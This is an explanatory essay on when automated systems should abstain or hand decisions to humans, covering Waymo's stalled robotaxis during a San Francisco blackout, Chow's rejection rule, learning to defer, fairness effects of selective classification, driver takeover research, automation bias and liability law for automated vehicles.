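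In the clearest misreadings, the car detects no problem, so it neither starts its fallback nor asks for help, however many staff are available. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of them had driven into a closed section of US Route 101 that month. Two days before the ban, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether a software update had stopped 2,895 Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March.

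The cases can be set side by side, with the blackout split in two because its first blocking car has no known cause.

| Case | Trigger | What the car did | Who could benefit | Who paid | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, dark junctions | Low confidence, followed by a late reply | Waited in place | Passengers and people crossing | Emergency crews, bus passengers, dispatchers, other drivers | Medical harm from the delays, and collisions avoided |
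| Blackout, substation fire | Unknown | Blocked traffic | Unknown | Firefighters | Why the car was there |
| Austin shooting | Unknown | Began a U-turn, according to Waymo | The ambulance, had the turn worked | Ambulance crew and a police officer | Whether the car was waiting for help |
| Cruise collision | A collision that the software misclassified | Pulled over | Traffic behind | The pedestrian | How much injury the dragging added |
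| Construction zones | None | Drove on | The passenger, who avoids a delay | Road workers, through added risk | How often it happens per mile |

Regulators have acted more firmly on the cases in the last row than on those in the first. Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that a California regulator said soon after the blackout that it was examining the stalled cars. But the recalls and restrictions that CBS News lists between December 2025 and November 2026 concern school buses and construction zones. Driving into a work zone is a clear violation with an obvious potential victim, whereas a car that waits too long at a junction has usually broken no comparable rule, and the harm it causes is spread over more people.

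### Why the cost is hard to count

The public evidence is biased in both directions. People film a robotaxi stuck in a junction but rarely one that crosses normally, so the videos from the blackout don't reflect the 7,000 successful crossings. The rise from six reports to 42 may also partly reflect people paying more attention to Waymos on a chaotic evening. But city staff were too busy to record everything. Transport controllers told SFMTA of more blocked vehicles than its 42 incidents include, and the agency believes the true number of interruptions to public transport was much higher.

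There is no good comparison with human drivers either, because nobody has published how many ordinary cars blocked junctions or hit each other at dark signals that evening, per mile or per crossing. The outage itself caused gridlock that would have made some of the Muni vehicles late anyway, and the city admits that it often can't separate the outage's effects from those of the stalled Waymos.

The state's measure also makes the burden on third parties harder to estimate, because it counts one stoppage event whether a car stands for three minutes in an empty side street or blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. Investigators would need to know where each stop happened, how long it lasted and roughly who was held up. Waymo holds much of this information, and SFMTA has asked the state to make the number, duration and location of stops public.

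### What crash rates add

Caution at junctions may help explain why Waymo's cars seem to crash less than human drivers. At the March hearing, Michael Magee, the company's head of government relations in California, said its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Across all its driving without a human at the wheel, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

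At the San Francisco rate, Waymo's cars would have 12 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100. Stalled cars would have to cause serious harm in 88 more cases over that distance to cancel out the gain. The known effects of the blackout include one ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and two fire responses that lost time or crew, but no confirmed injury. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with its cars has probably reduced serious harm overall, even counting the harm from stops.

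The figures come from a company with an interest in the result, and they depend on whether the human drivers used for comparison were chosen fairly. They also measure the whole driving system, most of which doesn't affect how a car waits at an unlit traffic light. A car might avoid crashes because it never gets drunk, sleepy or distracted, and it would keep that advantage if it moved out of an ambulance's way more quickly.

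After the blackout, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company can now inform its cars of a regional outage so that they don't need to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Either this change slightly raises the risk of collision at those junctions, or many of the confirmations had been adding delay without much safety. Comparing collision rates at dark lights before and after the change would help show which is true, though such crossings may be too rare to give a quick answer.

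Crash rates per mile also average over thousands of ordinary days, when a stalled car is one obstacle among many and a remote assistant soon answers. In a blackout, hundreds of cars can need help at once, just as more people are calling for ambulances and fire engines. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. that Saturday, compared with a daily average of 507. City officials are more worried about a larger fleet in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake that starts fires and closes roads. A good safety record on normal days gives them little information about how many cars would block the road in such an emergency.

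## When should a system abstain, and which people lose by it?

Waymo's cars requested help at dark traffic lights when their confidence was low, so someone at the company had to set the confidence threshold. Designers of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, make the same choice when they let a program abstain or pass a case to a person. A rule published in 1970 gives the best threshold once the designer knows how bad an error and an abstention each are, so the threshold depends on whose harm the designer counts.

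### Chow's rule

The rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition, where a program can leave a doubtful letter unread. Suppose a classifier's best answer for a case has a probability p of being wrong, an error costs E and abstaining costs A. Answering then has an expected cost of p × E, while abstaining always costs A. The classifier should abstain when

p × E > A, which is the same as p > A ÷ E

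For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for abstaining at c. The classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and abstains in between. With c = 0.2, it abstains when the probability of yes is between 20% and 80%. The better of two answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong, so if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error, the classifier should always answer.

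The penalty for abstaining can also differ from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Two patients may have equally doubtful scans, but if one can safely wait a day and the other can't, they need different thresholds.

Chow's rule is still a benchmark for newer methods. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, proves that its own method can match the rule for any abstention penalty. But the rule is optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, a condition that *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A classifier that estimates its chance of error at 5% when it is actually 30% will answer cases on which it should abstain.

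### Risk-coverage curves

Designers who can't measure the harm from wrong decisions and from abstentions often compare many thresholds instead. For each threshold, they plot the system's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides itself, against its risk, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Risk usually falls as coverage falls, because the system abstains on the most doubtful cases first.

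Chow found that the threshold is also the rate at which further abstentions remove errors, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. When the threshold is 30%, the next 100 abstentions remove about 30 errors. Once it has been lowered to 10%, another 100 remove only about 10.

A risk-coverage curve helps a designer judge whether a system should abstain more often, but it doesn't show what happens to the people whose cases the system leaves undecided. A system that decides 60% of its cases with a 1% error rate sits at the same point on the curve whether the people in the other 40% see an expert within the hour or wait six months.

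### When someone else pays for the wait

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10, and passing a case to a human causes the operator a loss of 1 for the human's time. By Chow's rule, the system should defer when the chance of error is above 10%. Now suppose each deferral also causes a loss of 2 to people who have to wait, such as the patient or others on the same doctor's list. The total loss from deferral is then 3, so the system should defer only when the chance of error is above 30%.

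| Chance of error | What deferral saves | Worth it at a cost of 1? | Worth it at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | No | No |
| 20% | 2 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 4 | Yes | Yes |

When the chance of error is 20%, deferral avoids an expected loss of 2 but causes a loss of 3, of which the people who wait bear 2. An operator who would have borne the loss from the error therefore still gains 1 by deferring. The same conflict between the operator's interest and the overall result arises in every case between 10% and 30%.

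An operator can also defer too rarely. If the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong answer and the operator bears only 2 of the 10, the operator's own threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. With two possible answers, the system would then never defer, even when the patient would gladly have waited.

These thresholds assume that the human is always right. If the human gets a share h of such cases wrong, deferral has an additional expected cost of 10 × h, and for a deferral cost of d the system should defer only when

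p > d ÷ 10 + h

| Human's error rate on these cases | Threshold if deferral costs 1 | Threshold if deferral costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 15% | 35% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, a system with two possible answers should not defer at all. The human's error rate must be measured on the kind of case the system would defer, which is usually harder than average. A radiologist who misreads 5% of all scans might misread 20% of those that a system classifies with low confidence.

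The cost of waiting isn't fixed either, since each deferred case lengthens the queue for the others. A single request for confirmation from a Waymo car normally cost little, but hundreds at once left cars standing in junctions. The more cases a system is already deferring, the higher its threshold should be. (A heavy workload may also make the human less accurate.)

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a classifier to take account of the human's strengths and weaknesses. Their method, called learning to defer, uses past cases for which the human's answer and the true answer are both known. Training minimises the sum of

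- the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong it is) on the cases it keeps
- the human's loss on the cases it passes on
- an optional fixed charge for each case it passes on.

They prove that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every input. They give the example of a classifier that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining, it would pass these melanomas to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the classifier should answer despite its low confidence.

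In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag extended the method to problems with more than two possible answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mozannar and Sontag also found a way to train a single classifier that treats deferral as one of its options.

Learning to defer can improve fairness as well as accuracy, because the system can send a biased human fewer cases from the group they are biased against. Madras and colleagues tested this on health insurance records and on the COMPAS data, which cover American defendants and are named after a tool courts used to score the risk of reoffending. They had no suitable records of human decisions, so they simulated three kinds of human: one accurate but indifferent to fairness, one strongly biased, and one unreliable for a particular group. To create the unreliable human, they reversed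 30% of the answers for younger defendants and for male patients.

In each situation, learning to defer did better than ordinary abstention. With the unreliable human, the system deferred more often for the group the human judged well, and it was more accurate at every rate of deferral. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy for their worst-off subgroup.

In the COMPAS simulation, however, the judge knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know when setting bail. This helped lower the judge's error rate to 24%, compared with 29% for a basic classifier. The tests show that the method can exploit differences between a human and a classifier, but they do not show that real judges differ from classifiers in such a useful way.

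Leitão and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describe several obstacles to using the method in practice. It needs a human answer for every training case, but fraud analysts may review only the hardest 5% of purchases. It also assigns each case separately, so if one analyst is better than all the others, it sends that analyst everything.

The classifier also learns to specialise in the cases it keeps, which makes it useless on those it normally passes to the analysts. If the analysts are unavailable, neither a human nor a competent classifier can decide those cases.

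### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining can make a system more accurate on average while widening the accuracy gaps between groups, and can even make it less accurate for some of them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that the gaps widened in five datasets where classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. They trained each classifier in the ordinary way, raised its confidence threshold step by step, and measured the accuracy of the remaining answers for each group. The classifiers had no information about group membership.

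| Dataset | What the classifier had to judge | Misleading clue | Accuracy for the worst-off group as abstentions rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays | A medical device such as a chest drain | Rose and fell |
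| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "not" | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose in all five datasets. In MultiNLI, every group benefited. When the classifier answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, the worst-off group was blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training photographs. The classifier was wrong about them more than half the time, and the more confident it was, the more likely it was to be wrong. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

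The reason is how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. In this invented example, a classifier judges 1,000 people in two groups.

| | Large group (900) | Small group (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 720 | 10 |
| Right, low confidence | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 30 | 30 |

If the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is low, its accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 90% to 96% for the large group and from 85% to 92% overall, but falls from 40% to 25% for the small group. Abstaining removes two-thirds of the wrong answers for the large group and few of the right ones. For the small group, it removes half of the wrong answers and three-quarters of the right ones.

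Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They score each answer by the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. When a group's scores are spread symmetrically around their average and meet a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold steadily increases the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below.

A classifier that reads X-rays can be confidently wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, including those not yet diagnosed or treated. Abstention doesn't protect them, because the classifier's confidence is high and the fallback never starts. Waymo's cars had the same problem when they drove into construction zones without detecting that anything was wrong.

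The study does not show how common this is in practice, because the researchers chose datasets with known misleading clues. They selected the X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of training cases.

It also measures only the answers the classifier gives, so it doesn't show that the worst-off group ends up with worse decisions. In the invented example, abstention halves the number of wrong automated answers for the small group, from 60 to 30. If humans then decide all the deferred cases correctly, 70% of the small group and 97% of the large group get the right decision, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 27. If the humans are right about only half of the small group's deferred cases, the group's accuracy stays at 40%, and its deferred members have waited without improving it. Either way, the system defers 60% of the small group but only 17% of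 the large one. Jones and colleagues left the downsides of abstaining, and the fairness of deferring some groups more often, to later work.

They propose making the classifier similarly accurate for every group before it starts to abstain. They retrained it with group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-off group in all five datasets, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, and it doesn't ensure that the system abstains equally often for each group.

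### What it costs to be deferred

Deferring a case can harm the person concerned even if the final decision is right. A patient may need more tests, which can be unpleasant or risky. A defendant whose bail decision waits for another hearing may spend that time in custody. A family whose loan is delayed may lose the house they wanted to buy.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this burden under British law. In one of its hypothetical cases, a lender withholds a model's prediction from its staff when the model is uncertain. Credit records often contain less information about people from groups that lenders have excluded in the past, so the model is more likely to be uncertain about them. These applicants go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay a loan can go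 through different procedures because the model has less data about one of their groups.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. The lender would have to justify the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, which would be difficult if deferral did not reduce them or if a less harmful method were available. The cases are hypothetical, so the analysis identifies a legal risk but does not measure how many people it affects.

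They prefer to show staff every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. This keeps all applicants in the same process and gives the loan officer more information. But an officer who sees the warning might refuse a loan that the model had tentatively recommended. Sargeant and colleagues cite 2023 research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that when people overruled an algorithm, most of their changes either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. This counts against the warnings, but also against the assumption that uncertain cases are safer with a human.

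Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to look for such effects before they use a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its facial recognition software for bias by race or sex, although nobody had proved that the software was biased. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

### What the remedies equalise

Calibration within groups makes a score mean the same thing in every group. If a lender's model gives applicants a 20% chance of default, about 20% of those applicants in each group should default. Without this calibration, Chow's rule would use the wrong probabilities for some groups and defer the wrong people. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a lender would find it harder to justify unequal deferral if better calibration could have prevented it.

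To calibrate the scores, developers need enough past cases with known outcomes from each group, and these are scarcest for the groups that most need the correction. Calibration also doesn't make waiting equal across groups, because accurate estimates of uncertainty may still send more people to manual review from groups the lender has little information about.

Group-specific thresholds can make predictions equally reliable across groups. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, tried this with COMPAS scores for 3,175 African-American and 2,103 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set two thresholds for each group and deferred decisions on defendants who scored in between. By deferring fewer than 20% of decisions, they made predictions of reoffending, and of not reoffending, about equally reliable for both groups. But the resulting system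 was much stricter towards African-American defendants.

They then tried to equalise two more measures: how often the system labels people who would not reoffend as likely to, and how often it labels people who would reoffend as unlikely to. Earlier researchers had proved that an imperfect system generally can't equalise all four measures at once. Canetti and colleagues avoided this limit by equalising them only among the people whose cases the system decided itself, which they could do in three ways.

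| Whose cases the system defers | Share of all decisions deferred |
|---|---|
| African-American defendants only | About 36% |
| White defendants only | About 25% |
| An equal share of each group | About 25% |

All three versions make the four measures equal, but they make different people wait. One defers only white defendants, about two-thirds of them, and another defers only African-American defendants, about 60% of them. The system even defers some people whose scores are fairly certain, to balance the statistics. The earlier proof still applies to the process as a whole, so the inequality can return when humans decide the deferred cases.

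Separate thresholds also can't directly protect the X-ray patients who have fluid but no device. A hospital can use a different threshold for everyone without a device, but it can't pick out those with fluid beforehand, because the classifier is supposed to find them.

Another approach is to fix how often the system abstains for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets the designer choose these rates, then finds the most accurate classifier that keeps to them. The method also gives favourable decisions at the same rate in every group, counting only the people it decides about. It can adjust an existing classifier using unlabelled data, so it is fairly easy to add. In the paper's experiments, a moderate rate of abstention recovered the accuracy that a classifier would otherwise lose by meeting this fairness condition.

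Equal abstention rates spread the waiting evenly across groups but can increase errors. In the invented example, the classifier abstained on 210 of the 1,000 people. If it had to abstain on the same share of each group, 21%, it would defer 21 people in the small group instead of 60. The other 39 would get automated answers that are wrong about half the time, which would add about 20 errors. In the large group, 39 more people would have to wait, but their automated answers would have been right 96% of the time, so deferring them would prevent fewer than two errors.

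Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes humans will handle the deferred cases accurately and fairly. The COMPAS tests can't show whether that assumption holds, because Madras and colleagues simulated the human and Canetti and colleagues stopped at the point of deferral. To find out whether a remedy helps people, researchers would have to follow the deferred cases to the end and record each group's final decisions and waiting times.

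## What happens to the person who is handed the decision?

An agent that defers gives someone else work to do, usually with a deadline and some of the blame if things go wrong. The receiver can improve on the agent's decision only with four things:

- Attention. They have to notice the request and stop what they were doing.
- Information. They need to know what is happening, including anything the agent failed to detect.
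- Authority. They must be able to carry out their decision or make someone else do so.
- Time. Enough must remain before the harm occurs for them to use the other three.

A radiologist who receives a doubtful scan often has the time, attention, information and authority to decide. A driver whose car hands back control at motorway speed has full authority over it but may lack the other three. A remote assistant may be attentive and have a camera view but cannot brake the car.

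### How quickly drivers take over

Most research on people who are handed a decision concerns drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a warning or visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average takeover times, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

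The fastest and slowest times come from very different tasks. People who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average in one study, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within a study are more informative.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
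| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task | 0.29 s longer |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The traffic result is especially doubtful because *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times. Age had no consistent effect.

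Extra time probably makes drivers slower because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them react faster.

An average doesn't show how much time is enough, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. The pooled figures also leave out people who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe amount of time.

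Takeover times recorded in real cars are different. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers may have been quicker because they were testing the cars and expecting trouble. Their review of 100 articles concludes that no fixed warning time suits everyone. A short warning leaves slow drivers without enough time, but drivers may dismiss a very early one as a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, but this still needs testing.

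### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested this with 113 drivers in a simulator. Each read from a side screen while the car drove at 110 km/h. The car then asked them to take over because a stationary vehicle was blocking the lane eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane.

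Fifty of the 113 drivers collided with something, most often the first of the faster cars. That car was visible in the mirror when the request came but was in the blind spot three seconds later. A driver who needed 2.7 seconds to reach the controls had little chance of seeing it unless they checked the mirror first. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. As a group, the 63 were better at recalling the other vehicles' positions and speeds.

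The researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers about evenly in an earlier study, so the 44% collision rate is not an estimate of how often real handovers end in a crash. It does show that drivers can react within eight seconds and still not have enough time to act safely.

Many drivers don't check their mirrors at all when they take over from an automated car. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study in which 97 people watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, solved puzzles or pretended to eat popcorn before taking over. They mostly looked at the road and the speedometer, and rarely at the mirrors. Phone users often took over quickly because they hadn't stopped using the phone. Putting the lid back on a pen could delay other participants, and some took more than ten seconds, the time that UN Regulation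 157 normally allows before the car may begin to stop.

A test that measured only takeover time would therefore rate a driver still playing Tetris above one who had carefully put a puzzle book away. The slow responses may overstate the problem, though, because nobody had told participants about the ten-second limit. They were told to take over when they felt ready and safe, and they had 30 seconds to do it.

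*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined the speed and quality of takeovers separately. In a simulator, 57 drivers completed 466 takeovers, each starting seven seconds before a collision. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings reacted sooner. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what drivers could handle and what the situation demanded. A better warning may therefore help drivers react sooner without much improving how well an overloaded driver takes over.

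The danger can peak just after a driver takes over from an automated system. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from real roads to study Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It analyses 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

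The riskiest moment often comes just after the human has taken charge. That doesn't mean the drivers caused the danger, because they tend to step in when a situation is getting worse, and braking takes time to have an effect.

Some drivers get no takeover request. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recreated the conditions of two 2022 crashes on a test track, using two Level 2 cars. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run. Lane warnings came about half a second before the car left its lane, but the researchers estimate that a driver needs at least 1.87 seconds to correct the steering. Most people would probably need longer, since the study used only two drivers, both experienced and briefed beforehand.

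### When many cars ask at once

Remote assistants have less authority than a driver. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that they give guidance and do not drive the cars. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, describes them watching live camera feeds and choosing a lane or proposing a path. The car can reject their advice, and Waymo says its software keeps using whatever information it has while it waits for that advice, according to NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*.

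This division of control means a slow or mistaken assistant can't directly steer a car into danger. But a car that needs an answer has to wait until an assistant reaches its request in the queue.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 assistants can each handle one request a minute, and 2,500 cars each ask for help once an hour. That produces about 42 requests a minute, which keeps the staff busy about 60% of the time. If the cars ask independently, there will rarely be more than 55 requests in a minute, so on an ordinary day the company appears to have plenty of staff.

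Now suppose a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask every five minutes:

- the 800 affected cars make 160 requests a minute
- the other 1,700 cars still make about 28
- the total is about 188, while the staff can answer 70.

The backlog grows by about 118 requests a minute but eventually levels off, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If the staff answer the 1,700 unaffected cars first, they can handle about 42 requests a minute from the other 800, so answering all 800 once takes about 19 minutes. In that time, each affected car drives for five minutes and waits for 14, so nearly 600 of them are standing still at any moment.

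Doubling the staff to 140 would cut the wait to about two minutes, but the staff would then be busy only 30% of the time on ordinary days. A company that wants to save money therefore has a reason to hire only enough people for an ordinary day, while much of the harm on a bad day falls on people stuck behind its cars.

A deferral that is safe for one agent can fail when many agents defer for the same reason, as happened with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. Testing one car wouldn't reveal the problem, because its request would get an answer within about a minute. In a hospital, if a new scanner produces images unlike those a classifier was trained on, the classifier may defer all of them to the radiologists, who will have a full workload again on the day the scanner arrives.

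### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

People who review loans, scans or insurance claims usually have more time than a driver, but they may not use it to form their own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review *Automation Bias* (2012) found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

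In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't remove it.

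These results probably overstate the problem for deferred cases, because a deferral shows the reviewer that the system is unsure. If the system also withholds its tentative answer, the reviewer has nothing to copy. But research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on overruled algorithms found that reviewers who reject a machine's suggestion don't necessarily improve on it.

Tiredness can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski and colleagues found that radiologists and trainees were slightly worse at detecting fractures after a day's work than before it. Those readers had worked an ordinary day, whereas someone who reviews only deferred scans doesn't get the easy ones. Each scan therefore probably takes more effort, but the study can't show how much faster that would tire someone.

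Reviewers may also lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the situations that need the most skill. A loan officer who sees only doubtful applications may forget what a normal one looks like.

### The moral crumple zone

When a handover goes badly, it is easy to blame the last person who touched the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design, according to a description of one of Elish's talks published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

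*This morning’s Observer column*, a newspaper piece about Elish's idea, applies it to three cases:

- Three Mile Island, 1979. A valve at the American nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.
- Air France Flight 447, 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the handover.
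- Uber, 2018. A self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and that software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The people in all three cases made mistakes, so the idea is useful only if it means they received more blame than their control justified. It fits the first two cases best. The plant operators had time and authority but misleading information, and the pilots had to work out which instruments to trust while the plane was already in trouble.

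The Uber case is less clear. The alert came too late for anyone to use, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. US crash investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them paying attention. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had helped to cause the failure, and only she faced criminal punishment. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

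One objection is that someone has to remain answerable. If limited control were always an excuse, safety drivers would have less reason to pay attention, and victims might find that everyone involved had only a small share of the responsibility.

Responsibility for harm can be shared between the person who receives the decision and the company, rather than falling entirely on whoever was nearest to the harm. The receiver can answer for what they could reasonably have done with the time and information they had, and the company for the number of staff, the timing of warnings and the decision to defer in the first place. Only the company can improve these things, so making it liable gives it a reason to do so.

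Aviation seems to support the opposite approach. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that US rules hold pilots legally responsible even while software is flying the plane, and that courts have upheld this. But the same rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. A remote assistant whose advice the car can reject has no comparable authority, so it would be unfair to hold the assistant responsible in the same way.

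Company liability doesn't fully protect the person handed the decision. An employer that pays for a crash can still dismiss the employee who answered the request, and prosecutors can still charge individuals.

### Who is liable during and after a handover

British law tries to specify when responsibility passes to the person taking over. In 2022 the Law Commissions proposed a legal role called the "user-in-charge", which the Department for Transport describes as someone who can take the controls but is not the driver and need not watch the road. Parliament adopted the role in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027.

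Under the Act, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. After the car signals them to take over, the immunity ends when they take control or when a set period runs out, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The company behind the system is responsible to regulators for how the car drives itself. Cars without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, an organisation whose duties include responding when a car sends an alert.

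The driver studies show two weaknesses in this arrangement. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds loses their immunity before they have had time to look around, and would have kept it longer by waiting. The danger also often peaks just after the switch, so the driver may be legally in charge at the worst moment of a situation that developed while the car was driving. A court could consider the short notice when deciding whether the driver was careless, but the driver would still have to defend themselves.

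Compensation is simpler. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer or the user was at fault.

German law leaves more responsibility with the human. Someone who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the road, but they must take back control without delay when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that they should. A driver can therefore be at fault for missing an obvious problem that the car did not signal. If the car injures someone, the driver is liable unless they can show they were not at fault, and the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault.

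American rules vary by state. With a Level 2 system, the human is generally the driver throughout, so there is legally no handover, even if the system switches off without warning. For cars that drive themselves, a 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law, even if the owner was not in the car. The objection about answerability can be met with this kind of rule, without making the remote assistant the driver.

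## What do language-model agents do when they run out of time or certainty?

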